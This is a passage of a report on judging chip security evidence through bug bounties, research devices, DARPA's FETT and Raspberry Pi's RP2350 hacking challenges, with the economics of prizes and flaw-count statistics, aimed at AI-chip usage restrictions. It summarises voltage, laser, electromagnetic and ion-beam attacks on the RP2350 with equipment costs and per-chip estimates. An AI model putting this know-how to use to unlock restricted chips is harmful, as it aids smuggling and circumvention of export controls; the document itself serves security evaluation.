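Microsoft had good reasons to fix flaws quickly, and it sent customers a fix for McAfee's attack in less than 30 days. But a real attacker wouldn't have reported the first flaw, and could have kept using it while searching for the next. Bozzato and colleagues wrote that the rules left researchers "handicapped in ways that an attacker would never be". Waiting to report a flaw was also risky, because some 70 people were searching at once and someone else might report it first. Bozzato's team submitted its simplest findings as early as possible, but McAfee still beat it to two flaws in its main attack.

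The team thought that this kind of contest would push people toward easy targets and leave the critical parts mostly unexamined. One possible solution it mentioned was for Microsoft to accept reports that assume the attacker already has a certain level of control. A device like Apple's research iPhone would have had a similar effect, because the access it gives researchers doesn't disappear with the next update.

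### How access changes the measured cost

A research device makes flaws easier to find, but it doesn't make the retail product easier to attack. Suppose two AI chips each have an outer protection that determines which software can start and an inner one that enforces a license. An attacker has to break both protections.

| | First maker | Second maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking the outer protection | $900,000 | $200,000 |
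| Cost of breaking the inner protection | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Attacker's total one-off cost | $950,000 | $800,000 |
| Team with $500,000 and a retail chip | Breaks nothing | Breaks the outer protection |
| Team with $500,000 and an opened chip | Breaks the inner protection | Breaks nothing |

The first maker's chip looks better than the second's in the test on retail chips, but worse in the test on opened chips. A real attacker would have to spend more to unlock the first chip, but only while its outer protection holds. If someone publishes a way around the outer protection of both chips, the cost of unlocking the first falls to about $50,000, while the second still costs about $600,000. A regulator who expects the chips to stay in use for years would want both tests.

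Research devices can also make an attack's per-chip cost look lower than it is. Suppose getting through the outer protection takes $5,000 of laser work on every chip, while the inner one has a software flaw that costs nothing to exploit again. A researcher given an opened chip would report a per-chip cost of zero, but a smuggler would pay $5,000.

Specially prepared samples distort certification laboratories' results in the same way, but the laboratories' scoring rules correct for it. Bug bounties and research device programs publish no such correction, so anyone comparing their results has to find out what access the researchers had.

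| Kind of access | What the tester receives | Who can get it | What a real attacker must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research iPhone | Control of the kernel and some firmware | Applicants whom Apple accepts | Break the retail phone's outer protections |
| Private Cloud Compute's virtual environment | The server software and some source code | Anyone with a suitable Mac | Reach a real server |
| Azure Sphere challenge | A development kit and help from engineers | 70 researchers | Take over a customer's application |
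| Laboratory samples | Opened chips, known keys and design documents | Licensed laboratories | Work without these, or steal them |

The time a researcher takes to find a software flaw in Apple's virtual environment is a fair guide to the time an attacker would need, because attackers can download the environment too. This estimate therefore needs the least correction. Estimates from the research iPhone need more, because an attacker would have to borrow, buy or steal one. Apple requires borrowers to keep the phone on their premises, which makes it harder to get, though probably still easier than a sample that never leaves the developer.

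Laboratory samples also suit physical attacks much better, since some hold known keys and laboratories expect to damage some of their chips. A phone on loan from Apple is poorly suited to invasive methods such as focused ion beam work. Of the three vendor programs, only the research iPhone program gives researchers the vendor's current hardware without ruling out physical attacks, and the access it adds is to software and firmware. A long record of research under any of these programs would therefore be weak evidence of how hard or expensive it is for an attacker who owns the device to glitch a chip or read out its keys in a laboratory.

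## Public attacks on a single chip design: DARPA's FETT and the Raspberry Pi challenges

Someone has to let outsiders damage real chips to find out what a laboratory attack costs. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small, inexpensive computers, did this in 2024 by offering a prize for reading a secret out of its new chip. In 2020, the US defense agency DARPA invited hundreds of researchers to attack several experimental processors on one shared platform. DARPA's test compared competing designs more fairly than separate vendor bounties do, but Raspberry Pi's showed much more about what a chip's owner can do to it.

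### DARPA's test of experimental processors

DARPA's bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), ran from July to October 2020. It was part of SSITH, a research program in which several teams designed processors to block common kinds of software attack. Programmers usually fix the flaws behind these attacks one at a time, but DARPA wanted hardware that would make whole classes of flaws useless to an attacker, even if the software still contained them.

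The designs were prototypes, so the company Galois built a platform that emulated them in the cloud, where researchers from the security company Synack could attack them remotely. The emulated systems ran common software with known flaws. An attacker might use such a flaw to take over a program on an ordinary processor, but a protected processor should stop the attempt. Anyone who succeeded had therefore beaten the hardware protection, which DARPA wanted to test.

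DARPA reported that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours attacking 980 emulated processors. They found 10 valid flaws, seven critical and three of high severity. Most arose from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system. A hardware protection can work as designed and still fail if the software around it configures it incorrectly. An AI chip's license check would have the same weakness if the check was sound but ordinary firmware controlled when it ran.

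FETT's record is more useful than a typical bounty's because it includes the hours spent, which show that many people made a serious attempt. But the published totals combine all the designs, so they can't be used to rank individual designs.

One of the prototypes was Morpheus, from the University of Michigan. It scrambles details that an attacker relies on, such as the locations of code in memory, and changes the scrambling several times a second, so whatever an attacker learns soon goes out of date. Its designers say that nobody broke it. That is quite possible, since researchers found only 10 flaws across several designs. The result is hard to judge, though, because the 13,000 hours of attack were spread across the designs, and the totals don't show how many went to Morpheus. It might have been 4,000 or 400. Morpheus could well have received less than its share, because researchers who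 earn money only for flaws have little reason to persist with an unfamiliar design if another looks easier.

FETT also left out physical attacks, which matter most when the attacker owns the chip. DARPA (2021) describes SSITH's target as hardware vulnerabilities that attackers exploit through software, and the researchers had only virtual access. Physical attacks would have been little use on this platform anyway, because an emulated processor follows the same logic as the planned chip but runs on entirely different circuitry. A voltage glitch that disrupts the emulation reveals almost nothing about the finished chip.

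In June 2021 DARPA released the platform to the public, along with tools for measuring a processor's security, speed, size and power use. Keith Rebello, who managed SSITH, hoped developers would help turn these into a common benchmark for comparing secure processors. The release included the processors the teams had started from, without the new protections. A tester can try the same attack on the original processor and on each protected version to see what the protection adds. None of the vendor programs in the previous sections has a control like this.

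### Raspberry Pi's one-dollar target

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor that runs a single device such as a display or a synthesizer. Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024 with security features that are unusual for an inexpensive chip:

- **One-time-programmable memory** permanently stores keys and security settings.
- **Secure boot** allows the chip to start only software that carries the right signature.
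- **Glitch detectors** halt the chip when they sense a suspicious dip in voltage.
- **A redundancy coprocessor** checks critical steps for errors and adds random delays, so that an attacker can't easily time a fault.

Raspberry Pi hired the well-known hardware hackers Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn to test its new chip's security features before launch. It then opened a public challenge with Roth's company, Hextree, at the hacker conference DEF CON. The first person to recover the secret stored on the chip within 30 days would win $10,000, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?*

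Anyone could set up the target at home. Participants wrote a 128-bit secret into a chip's one-time memory, turned on secure boot, locked the chip down and loaded a signed program that blocked further access to the secret. They then had to recover the secret. Everyone therefore attacked the same protections, configured the same way, and Raspberry Pi could easily tell whether someone had succeeded. Hextree sold a circuit board that made it easier to disturb the chip's power or clock. Raspberry Pi had published the code built into the chip, so participants didn't need to extract it before looking for weaknesses.

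DEF CON handed out 30,000 attendee badges containing the chip, but nobody claimed the prize in the first month. Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?* announced that the company was doubling the prize to $20,000 and extending the deadline to the end of the year. A reader commented that the badges were a poor way to take part because the set-up would have changed them permanently. The reader added that the alternative, Raspberry Pi's own board, had only just become available in the United States.

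By the end of December, Raspberry Pi had four valid entries. Marius Muench, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, said his had taken several months and many dead ends. The original 30 days were too short for that kind of work. If the challenge had ended on schedule, the prize would have gone unclaimed, even though people could break the chip with less than $1,000 of equipment.

### Five attacks on the same secret

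Raspberry Pi's terms offered a single $20,000 prize, with judges choosing the winner. The company instead paid each of the four entrants in full, according to its *Security through transparency*. Hextree found a fifth attack under a separate contract.

Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, attacked the power supply of the one-time memory. The chip reads a known value just before its security settings to guard against power faults. Cullen found that if the power dropped right after this check, the chip would keep reading the known value instead of the real settings. That value happened to switch the debugging port back on.

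Muench made the chip run unsigned software by briefly lowering its supply voltage during a restart. Slides by Muench, Cullen and colleagues for *Security through Transparency* (2025) explain that the designers had calibrated the glitch detectors, which should have made this difficult, for the chip's normal speed, but the program that handled the restart ran from a slower clock.

Kévin Courdesses used a laser to get past the detectors. After grinding away part of the package to expose the back of the chip, Courdesses used one well-timed pulse to make the chip check the signature on a genuine program and then run a different one. Laser fault injection normally requires professional laboratory equipment, but Courdesses built the system at home. It used a 3D-printable microscope stage, according to Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025), and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts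 the cost of such systems below €1,000. Courdesses also released the manufacturing files under the name courk, in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), so others can skip much of the design work.

Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which disturb a small area of the chip that the detectors may not cover. Two pulses at the right moments prevented the chip from locking its memory.

A team at the security company IOActive read the memory directly by stripping the layers of wiring above it and scanning what was left with a focused ion beam, which showed the stored bits as light and dark spots. Synopsys, which supplies this type of memory, had called its contents "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack". Neighboring bits share a contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of the pair is set. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, argue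 that this partial reading is probably enough to recover a key, since the neighboring cells may be empty or the remaining possibilities few enough to try.

| Attacker | Kind of attack | Equipment and approximate cost | Effect on the chip | Fixed in the 2025 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Fault injection through the memory's power supply | Simple voltage equipment, well under $1,000 | Permanent alterations | Yes |
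| Muench | Fault injection through the main power supply | Simple voltage equipment, relatively inexpensive | None needed | Yes; a setting also blocks it on older chips |
| Courdesses | Laser fault injection | Home-built laser system, under €1,000 | Part of the package ground away | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic fault injection | Pulse generator and coil; no published estimate | None needed | Yes; on older chips, owners can disable updates over USB |
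| IOActive | Invasive reading with an ion beam | Several hundred thousand dollars to buy, or $200 an hour to rent ($400 to $600 with an operator) | Destroyed | No; owners can store secrets in a different form |

Most of the information about which attacks alter the chip comes from Muench and colleagues, who published the materials for all five. The costs cover only equipment, not labor, which was probably the largest expense in Muench's case.

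### The price of the next chip

The expensive ion beam attack was quick to develop. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks of initial work on practice chips, then one to two days per target. Attacking each chip would cost $3,200 to $9,600, assuming eight-hour days and a rented machine and operator. Keysight assumes several days per chip, which would raise the figure. Some chips would also break during preparation.

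A voltage attack, by contrast, took months to find, but an attacker could then build it into a modchip, a small circuit added to a device to repeat an attack automatically. Keysight says modchips typically cost under $100.

For 10,000 chips, modchips would therefore cost up to about $1 million, plus the labor of installing them. Reading 10,000 chips with an ion beam would cost $32 million to $96 million and occupy one machine for 40 to 80 working years. An attacker who wanted a single secret might well prefer the ion beam, because it avoids months of searching for a fault.

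All this assumes that each chip holds its own secret rather than a key that every device shares. Manufacturers make this choice when they load their keys, and the challenge didn't test it.

### What Raspberry Pi changed

After the challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults when the timing was uncertain, and how expensive and complex laser attacks were. The company had designed the chip and employed expert testers before launch, but it still misjudged what an attack would take. A chip maker's private estimate of the difficulty or expense of an attack therefore deserves some skepticism, even when the maker is trying to be accurate.

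In July 2025, the company released a revised chip, the A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that the A4 fixes every attack in the table except the ion beam one. For that attack, Raspberry Pi recommends storing each bit together with its opposite, so that every pair looks the same under the beam. It also suggests spreading a secret over a larger block of data, in case someone improves the technique.

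Raspberry Pi can't make these repairs to chips people already own. It had sold more than half a million boards in the Pico 2 family by then. It stopped making the old version and withdrew the remaining stock of bare chips, but a customer commented that one board reseller intended to sell its old stock first. Buyers can tell the versions apart by a mark on the package. Anyone comparing chips from two makers needs to check which revision the evidence applies to. For AI chips under a usage restriction, a corrected revision might also make the older chips more attractive to smugglers.

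The ion beam result may also affect other companies' products, since many chips store keys in this kind of memory. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), a longer paper by the IOActive team, rejects manufacturers' claims that this memory is much harder to read than other types. At the time of the challenge, however, the team had tested only the RP2350's memory block. Leading AI chips have much smaller features, which could make the technique harder to use on them.

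### Hired testers beside a public prize

Raspberry Pi hired Hextree to evaluate the secure boot process, the coprocessor and the glitch detectors while the public prize was still open. The contract guaranteed that at least one capable team would spend time on the chip, so when nobody claimed the prize in the first month, the company had another source of evidence about the chip's security.

Hired testers can also report findings that wouldn't win a prize. Hextree found that the detectors, even at their most sensitive setting, missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible with some effort. It also found that an attacker could measure the supposedly random delays through side channels. Someone competing for $20,000 had little reason to write up either finding unless it led to the secret, but both help a buyer judge how much harder the protections make an attack.

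Public entrants still found attacks that Hextree had not found under its contract, although Hextree knew the chip well from working on it before launch and helping to design the challenge. The four winning entries and Hextree's own attack each used a different weakness, which suggests that there were more to find, a possibility the next section examines.

A vendor that pays for testing can also influence it, as with certification laboratories. Raspberry Pi published the flaws that Hextree found, but another company might have kept them private.

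### The repaired chip meets a better laboratory

In 2026, Antoine Plin, an intern at the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, attacked the A4. The original challenge was over, but Plin copied its protections onto an A4 chip and set the glitch detectors to their maximum sensitivity. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), a post from Ledger's security team, describes the result, and Plin's *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) gives the full method.

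The hard part was finding where to aim the laser. Circuits emit a very faint infrared light when they switch, so Plin photographed the back of the chip while it repeatedly changed the setting that controls debugging. Plin made five comparisons, each requiring about 11 hours of exposures. The images narrowed the search enough that the successful laser scan covered only about 0.006 percent of the chip's logic area. The scan revealed two spots where a pulse could turn debugging back on. Once Plin had calibrated the laser, the sequence took as little as five seconds.

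The chip's program had already locked the secret during startup, so debugging access alone didn't expose it. Plin got around the lock with a recovery reset, which restarts the chip without running the program that applies it. The designers had stored the permanent "no debugging" setting in eight copies to protect it from faults, but a single unprotected register could override it. Plin says firmware can't fully prevent the attack.

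The equipment cost about $250,000, compared with less than €1,000 for Courdesses's laser. This doesn't mean the A4 is 250 times harder to break than the original, because Ledger can use the same laboratory for many projects, and nobody has shown that a cheaper laser would fail now that Plin has published the positions. The ion beam attack also still works on the A4 when owners store their secrets in the ordinary way, and it costs several thousand dollars per chip. It is better to compare the cheapest known attack on each version, which has become much more expensive to repeat, going from a modchip at under $100 on the original to a few days in a laboratory on the A4.

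Plin tested only one chip, and the paper doesn't give the total labor. Preparing each chip means opening its package from the back, which takes skilled work. Ledger told Raspberry Pi about the attack on July 28, 2026. A year earlier, Raspberry Pi had said it had no plans for another revision of the chip but would respond if new problems appeared.

### The challenge that nobody has won

In July 2025, alongside the A4, Raspberry Pi opened another challenge, this time for side-channel attacks on its version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Device makers can keep their software encrypted outside the chip, and the RP2350 decrypts it when the device starts. A side-channel attack on that step may need power recordings of hundreds of thousands or millions of decryptions.

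The company's code has two main defenses. It splits each sensitive value into several random pieces, so no single measurement reveals the value, and shuffles the order of operations, so measurements don't line up. Participants could use any side-channel method and any version of the chip. The prize was again $20,000, but Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* specified that only the first successful person or team would win, so anyone who expected strong competition had less reason to try.

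The company originally set a three-month deadline. In the autumn, it extended the deadline to December 31 after talking to several teams, some of which were reportedly making progress (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2*, 2025). These conversations show that people were attempting the challenge.

By January 2026 nobody had won, and Raspberry Pi made the task easier by switching off the shuffling and the random timing, which left the split values as the main defense. It also supplied an emulated version so that people without measuring equipment could look for weaknesses, and invited participants to report partial results. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that in its own tests the company could distinguish an all-zeros key from an all-ones key, but couldn't narrow down a normal key by much.

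The company extended the deadline to April 30, and later to October 31, 2026. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced a winner or any other outcome.

Weakening the target in stages is a useful way to learn from a challenge that nobody wins. If someone breaks the version without shuffling, the company will know that shuffling provided much of the protection. If nobody does, the remaining defense looks better, and there is some reason to think the full version is stronger still. But nobody may have won because the prize is too small. One reader commented that it was "way too low to attract those with the skills and the will". The work could take a specialist team months, and $20,000 wouldn't cover many months of salaries.

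The firmware may not stay secret even if the encryption routine is secure, because the key is in the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which IOActive's team read with an ion beam and Plin reached with a laser. Neither attack qualifies for the prize, because neither uses a side channel, but a real attacker can use any method. The unclaimed prize is therefore evidence only about side-channel attacks, and there may be easier ways to get the key.

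### Using a challenge to compare chips

| | FETT | Raspberry Pi, 2024 | Raspberry Pi, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | Several, on one platform | One | One |
| Target | Emulated processors | Real chips | Real chips, with an optional emulation |
| Physical attacks | No | Any | Side channels only |
| Hours of work | Total for all designs | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Unprotected version for comparison | Yes | No | Partly, after January 2026 |
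| Detailed accounts of attacks | Totals and a general description | All five attacks | None so far |

FETT meets most of the requirements for a fair comparison, but it lacks physical attacks and separate figures for each design. Raspberry Pi's 2024 challenge provided that missing evidence. Because the entrants published their methods, an outsider can estimate the cost of each attack on the first chip and on every further chip. Paying all four entrants was important because the single-prize rule might have rewarded only one voltage attack and given the laser and ion beam teams much less reason to enter again.

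The RP2350's low price also helped. One chip cost $1.10 in 2025, so a researcher could ruin a hundred for about $110. If an AI chip maker ran a similar challenge without supplying chips, hardly anyone could afford the failed attempts, and an unclaimed prize would mostly reflect the chip's price.

Raspberry Pi has run its challenges only on its own product, so they can't rank it against a rival. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Ledger's team, which also tried a laser on the TROPIC01, a security chip whose maker publishes the design. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the team bypassed the signature check and ran its own firmware, but the chip's secret storage held. A similar attack by the same laboratory recovered the secret from the RP2350. This is modest evidence that the TROPIC01 protects stored secrets better, since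 the attackers had similar skills and tools in both cases. For a firmer conclusion, a buyer would need to know how long the team worked on each chip and whether it stopped work on the TROPIC01 because the storage was strong or because it had already found enough to publish.

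## What can be inferred from paid and unclaimed prizes

Raspberry Pi's second prize went more than a year without an announced winner. A buyer could take that as a sign that the encryption is strong or that the $20,000 prize was too small to attract skilled attackers. Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such results since the 1990s, when companies often advertised prizes for breaking their products.

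### Schneier's objection and Schechter's proposal

Schneier (1998) argued in *Crypto-Gram* that a product that survives a contest isn't obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest. One reason is that the rules rarely match a real attack. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted text and offered a prize for recovering the original. Nobody won, even though cryptographers have repeatedly broken FEAL by other methods.

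An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence of security because nobody controls the contestants' effort or skill. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all have tried the same thing, or may not be competent. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate in 1998, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, too little to read through the code. Schneier compares such a contest to offering $10,000 to anyone who can steal a book from his house. If nobody does it, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. He concludes that the measure of a product's trustworthiness is how much analysis it has received.

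Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, took nearly the opposite view. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. A vendor would offer a reward for every new flaw, fix each one and continue until the reports stopped. It could then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could do it for less would have collected the money.

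The vendor could also offer a reward for a flaw in a competitor's product. If someone sells the vendor a flaw for $100, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the competitor's cost to break is at most $100. If the vendor's $250 reward for a flaw in its own product goes unclaimed, the vendor would have shown that its product is the more secure of the two. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without passing the flaw to either company.

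Schechter and Schneier both regard the prizes RSA offered for breaking its encryption as a success, but for different reasons. Schechter says the reward of up to $200,000 set a reassuring lower bound on the cost of breaking it. Schneier says the money hardly mattered, because researchers already wanted to work on those problems. If Schneier is right, an unclaimed prize is good evidence only for targets that many capable people would study anyway. RSA's mathematics was such a target, but the license check in one company's AI chip may not be.

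Schechter's lower bound also requires that the vendor has fixed every known flaw. A software company can do this with updates, but a chip maker often can't, as with the ion beam attack on the RP2350. Once someone has demonstrated an attack that the maker can't fix, an unclaimed reward for a new one doesn't set a lower bound on the cost of breaking the chip.

### Rising rewards and how a vendor could cheat

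Schechter also suggested letting the reward rise until someone claims it. For example, it might start at $10,000 and grow by $1,000 a week. A researcher who has found a flaw would like to wait, but the longer they wait, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw and claim the money. The claimed reward is therefore a rough guide to what the flaw cost to find. A claim at $34,000 after 24 weeks suggests a harder target than one at $12,000 after two.

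Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analyzed this scheme as an auction and looked for ways to abuse it. A vendor could reset a reward that had grown uncomfortably large by having an accomplice report a planted flaw. A vendor that no longer wanted to pay could use up the promised budget the same way. An independent party that checks reports and holds the money would prevent some of this abuse, and Ozment thinks the damage to the vendor's reputation would discourage much of the rest.

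Ozment also points out that a vendor may look worse for having offered rewards. A competitor that offers no rewards could advertise that researchers have found four flaws in the vendor's product and none in its own.

### The size of the prize and who takes part

Suppose an attempt would cost an outsider C, including labor, equipment and ruined chips, and that the outsider has a chance p of winning a prize P. Someone who cares only about the money will try if

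p × P > C

With a $20,000 prize and a 20 percent chance of winning, only people whose costs are under $4,000 will take part. At Schneier's old rate of $125 an hour, $4,000 buys 32 hours of work.

| Prize | Highest cost worth paying if p = 0.2 | Hours at $125 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4,000 | 32 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 160 |
| $1,000,000 | $200,000 | 1,600 |

The rules also affect p. Suppose five equally good contestants each have a 50 percent chance of breaking a chip, and the prize is $20,000. If the sponsor pays everyone who succeeds, each contestant can justify spending up to $10,000. If the sponsor pays only the first to succeed, as in Raspberry Pi's second challenge, each contestant's chance of winning falls to about 19 percent and the justifiable spending to about $3,900.

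Schechter's lower bound is therefore too high. An unclaimed $20,000 prize suggests at most that nobody who knew about it expected to succeed for less than about $4,000, and that figure depends on how likely they thought they were to succeed. If a chip has a reputation for being very strong, skilled researchers may put their chance of success at 2 percent and not try, even if the chip is easy to break. Ozment concedes that the reward only approximates the cost, because it also has to cover risk and the trouble of making a claim.

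A paid prize isn't a strict upper limit on the cost of an attack. The $20,000 that Marius Muench won for breaking the RP2350 would pay for four weeks of work at $125 an hour, but the project took several months. It also led to a conference paper, and Raspberry Pi quotes Muench as saying it was "plenty of fun". A company that had to pay for the same work might have spent several times the prize. But a paid prize does show that the attack exists and that at least one person was willing to hand it over for that amount.

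### Rival buyers and finders who keep quiet

A researcher who finds a flaw may be able to sell it to someone other than the sponsor. If a rival buyer offers $100,000 for a flaw that would win the $20,000 prize, a researcher willing to sell to either can justify spending up to $20,000 on a search with a 20 percent chance of success, five times what the prize alone would justify. More people will then attack the chip, but the prize could stay unclaimed because the rival buyer pays more for the flaw.

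Schechter expected the reward to reveal many of the flaws sold on the black market, because anyone who bought one could also claim the reward. Ozment replies that this fails when the black market pays more than the vendor. A seller could also take the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals, who could use it until the vendor fixes it. If the flaw is in hardware that the vendor can't fix, it could remain valuable to them for as long as people use the chip.

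Evidence on what vendors' rivals pay is mixed. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market, found prices there similar to or higher than those in legitimate markets. But Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, cites a US criminal case in which a broker that advertised up to $20 million paid about $162,000 per exploit. If that is typical, large vendor rewards compete with brokers better than their advertised prices suggest.

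A single sale price can also understate a flaw's value to the seller. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) suggested using the market price of a flaw as a proxy for a product's security, and gave the example of an exploit for a Windows image format that Russian groups had sold for $4,000. The groups sold it to anyone who could pay, so fifty buyers would have brought in $200,000.

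*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* presents an economic model of a company deciding whether to offer a bounty. The model groups hackers by how much they could gain from misusing a flaw. Those with little to gain search only if there is a reward. Those with somewhat more to gain would attack without a reward, but report the flaw if the reward is large enough. Those with the most to gain always attack. In the model, a bounty makes the product more secure overall, but it can lead this last group to try harder because the company relies on the bounty and searches less itself. The paper also mentions Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, when its highest listed reward was $10,000.

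*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply to Schneier, points out that a contestant who succeeds may prefer to stay silent, wait until the product ships and then use the attack for a larger gain. That gain grows with the number of copies in use. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, analyze thieves who use a single flaw against many organizations that run the same system. Ozment applies this logic to rewards: a product is safe only if everything it protects, added up over all customers, is worth no more than the unclaimed reward.

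A prize for breaking the usage restrictions on AI chips would probably be far smaller than the attack is worth to a smuggler. If a smuggler gains $2,000 on each unlocked chip after paying for the work, an attack is worth $20 million over 10,000 chips. A smaller prize can still attract researchers who have no contact with smugglers and no wish to break the law. If it goes unclaimed, that is evidence about how hard those researchers found the chip to break. It helps a regulator only if enough of them tried and they were about as skilled as the people smugglers could hire.

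Rainer Böhme looked for prices that would depend less on a single sponsor. In a 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*, he said the existing market was neither structured nor liquid. In a paper quoted in the Financial Cryptography post, he compared several alternatives and favored insurance and exploit derivatives. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays out if an exploit for a product appears by a certain date. If a contract that would pay $100 trades at $30, traders think the chance of an exploit is about 30 percent. Böhme considered such prices a timely indicator of security. They would be less useful for a specialized chip that few traders understand, and someone would still have to test it.

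### Counting hours of search

If the tester records the hours, Schneier's measure, the amount of analysis, can be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate at which searchers find flaws. The simplest model assumes a constant average rate of r flaws per hour, so the chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−rH). If r is 3/H, this chance is about 5 percent, and at any higher rate searchers would very probably have found at least one flaw. Statisticians therefore call 3/H the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. After 3,000 hours without a flaw, for example, the limit is one flaw per 1,000 hours.

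When searchers find flaws, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one flaw, 7.8 for three and 17 for ten. DARPA counted 10 flaws in FETT's roughly 13,000 hours, so the best estimate is one flaw per 1,300 hours, and the upper limit on the rate is about one per 770 hours.

Suppose two vendors have their chips tested under the same conditions. Vendor A's testers find no flaws in 1,000 hours, and Vendor B's find three in 10,000 hours.

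| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of search | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flaws found | 0 | 3 |
| Upper limit on the rate | One per 333 hours | One per 1,290 hours |
| Lowest likely labor cost per flaw, at $125 an hour | $42,000 | $161,000 |

Vendor A's cleaner record is weaker evidence of security than Vendor B's. Testing rules out a cost below about $161,000 per flaw for Vendor B's chip, but only below about $42,000 for Vendor A's. If both chips yielded an average of one flaw per 3,333 hours of search, a test as short as Vendor A's would find nothing 74 percent of the time. If Vendor A's chip were three times easier to break, the test would still find nothing 41 percent of the time.

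Vendor A's chip may well be the better one, but Vendor A would need about 3,900 hours without a flaw to match Vendor B's upper limit. A regulator that sees only the flaw counts would rank the two records in the wrong order.

### Where the constant rate breaks down

The model assumes that every hour of search is equally likely to produce a flaw, that the target doesn't change and that everyone who finds a flaw reports it. Taken alone, the counts from the RP2350 challenge of 2024 are compatible with the first assumption, even though nobody won in the first month and four people or teams had valid entries by the end of December. At a constant rate of four entries in slightly under five months, a month with none would occur more than 40 percent of the time.

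Muench explored many dead ends and rebuilt the setup many times before anything worked, so someone's first 50 hours on an unfamiliar chip are unlikely to produce an attack. A thousand hours from three dedicated people is a much harder test than a thousand hours from 100 people who each gave up after ten, but the model treats them as equal. In FETT, more than 580 researchers shared about 13,000 hours, an average of about 22 hours each. Some surely worked much longer, but many probably did little more than learn how the processors worked.

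Returns on search time eventually diminish. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in a given bug bounty program. Another 1,000 hours from people who have already searched for a year is probably worth less than 1,000 hours from skilled newcomers.

The RP2350 challenge also changed while it ran. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize, which gave people a reason to put in more hours per month, and the board outsiders needed became easier to buy. The winners used different kinds of equipment, and a thousand hours of voltage glitching provide no information about how well the chip resists an ion beam. A buyer needs to know the hours spent on each kind of attack, because a total could hide that nobody tried the cheapest one.

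The target can also change during a contest, as it did in FETT, where DARPA deployed and verified three fixes. Some of the later hours therefore went into attacking a slightly different product. The model also comes from work on ordinary reliability. Rescorla notes in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) that reliability studies typically cover all faults rather than security flaws. Attackers look for security flaws on purpose rather than finding them by accident, as happens with ordinary faults.

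These problems usually make the 3/H limit too optimistic, because hours spent by inexperienced testers or on repeated work inflate H. The limit is more reliable for comparing two chips that similar people tested in the same way, since many of the errors then affect both.

### What duplicates say about flaws still unfound

When two teams search the same product separately, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

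Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, five of which the first team also found. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws, which would make the total about 60. The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. If they had found 12 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 25, and only about two would remain.

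| | Small overlap | Large overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First team's flaws | 20 | 20 |
| Second team's flaws | 15 | 15 |
| Found by both | 5 | 12 |
| Estimated total (20 × 15 ÷ overlap) | 60 | 25 |
| Estimated still unfound | 30 | 2 |

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so the estimate tends to be too low. Rescorla and Ozment disagreed about how strong this effect is. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws more or less at random, so two people rarely find the same one. Ozment thought some flaws are easier to find than others, and later collected what he considered strong anecdotal evidence of people independently finding the same flaw (Ozment's doctoral dissertation).

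Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. RAND used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of flaws in browsers and Android and estimated that people found 15 to 20 percent of them at least twice within a year. If a product had 20 newly published flaws in a year, RAND's rate would imply a total of about 350 similar flaws, and the rates in *Taking Stock* would imply 100 to 130.

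An estimate that can vary by a factor of three isn't precise enough to rank two vendors. The difference may come from the data, since the private collection held flaws that somebody had chosen to keep for attacks, while public records include many that are easy to find. But in both studies, most flaws went a year without being found by anyone else, which makes it less likely that a public prize will expose a secret attack. At RAND's rate, someone who kept a flaw secret for five years would have about a 75 percent chance that nobody else had found it. At 17.5 percent a year, the chance would be about 38 percent.

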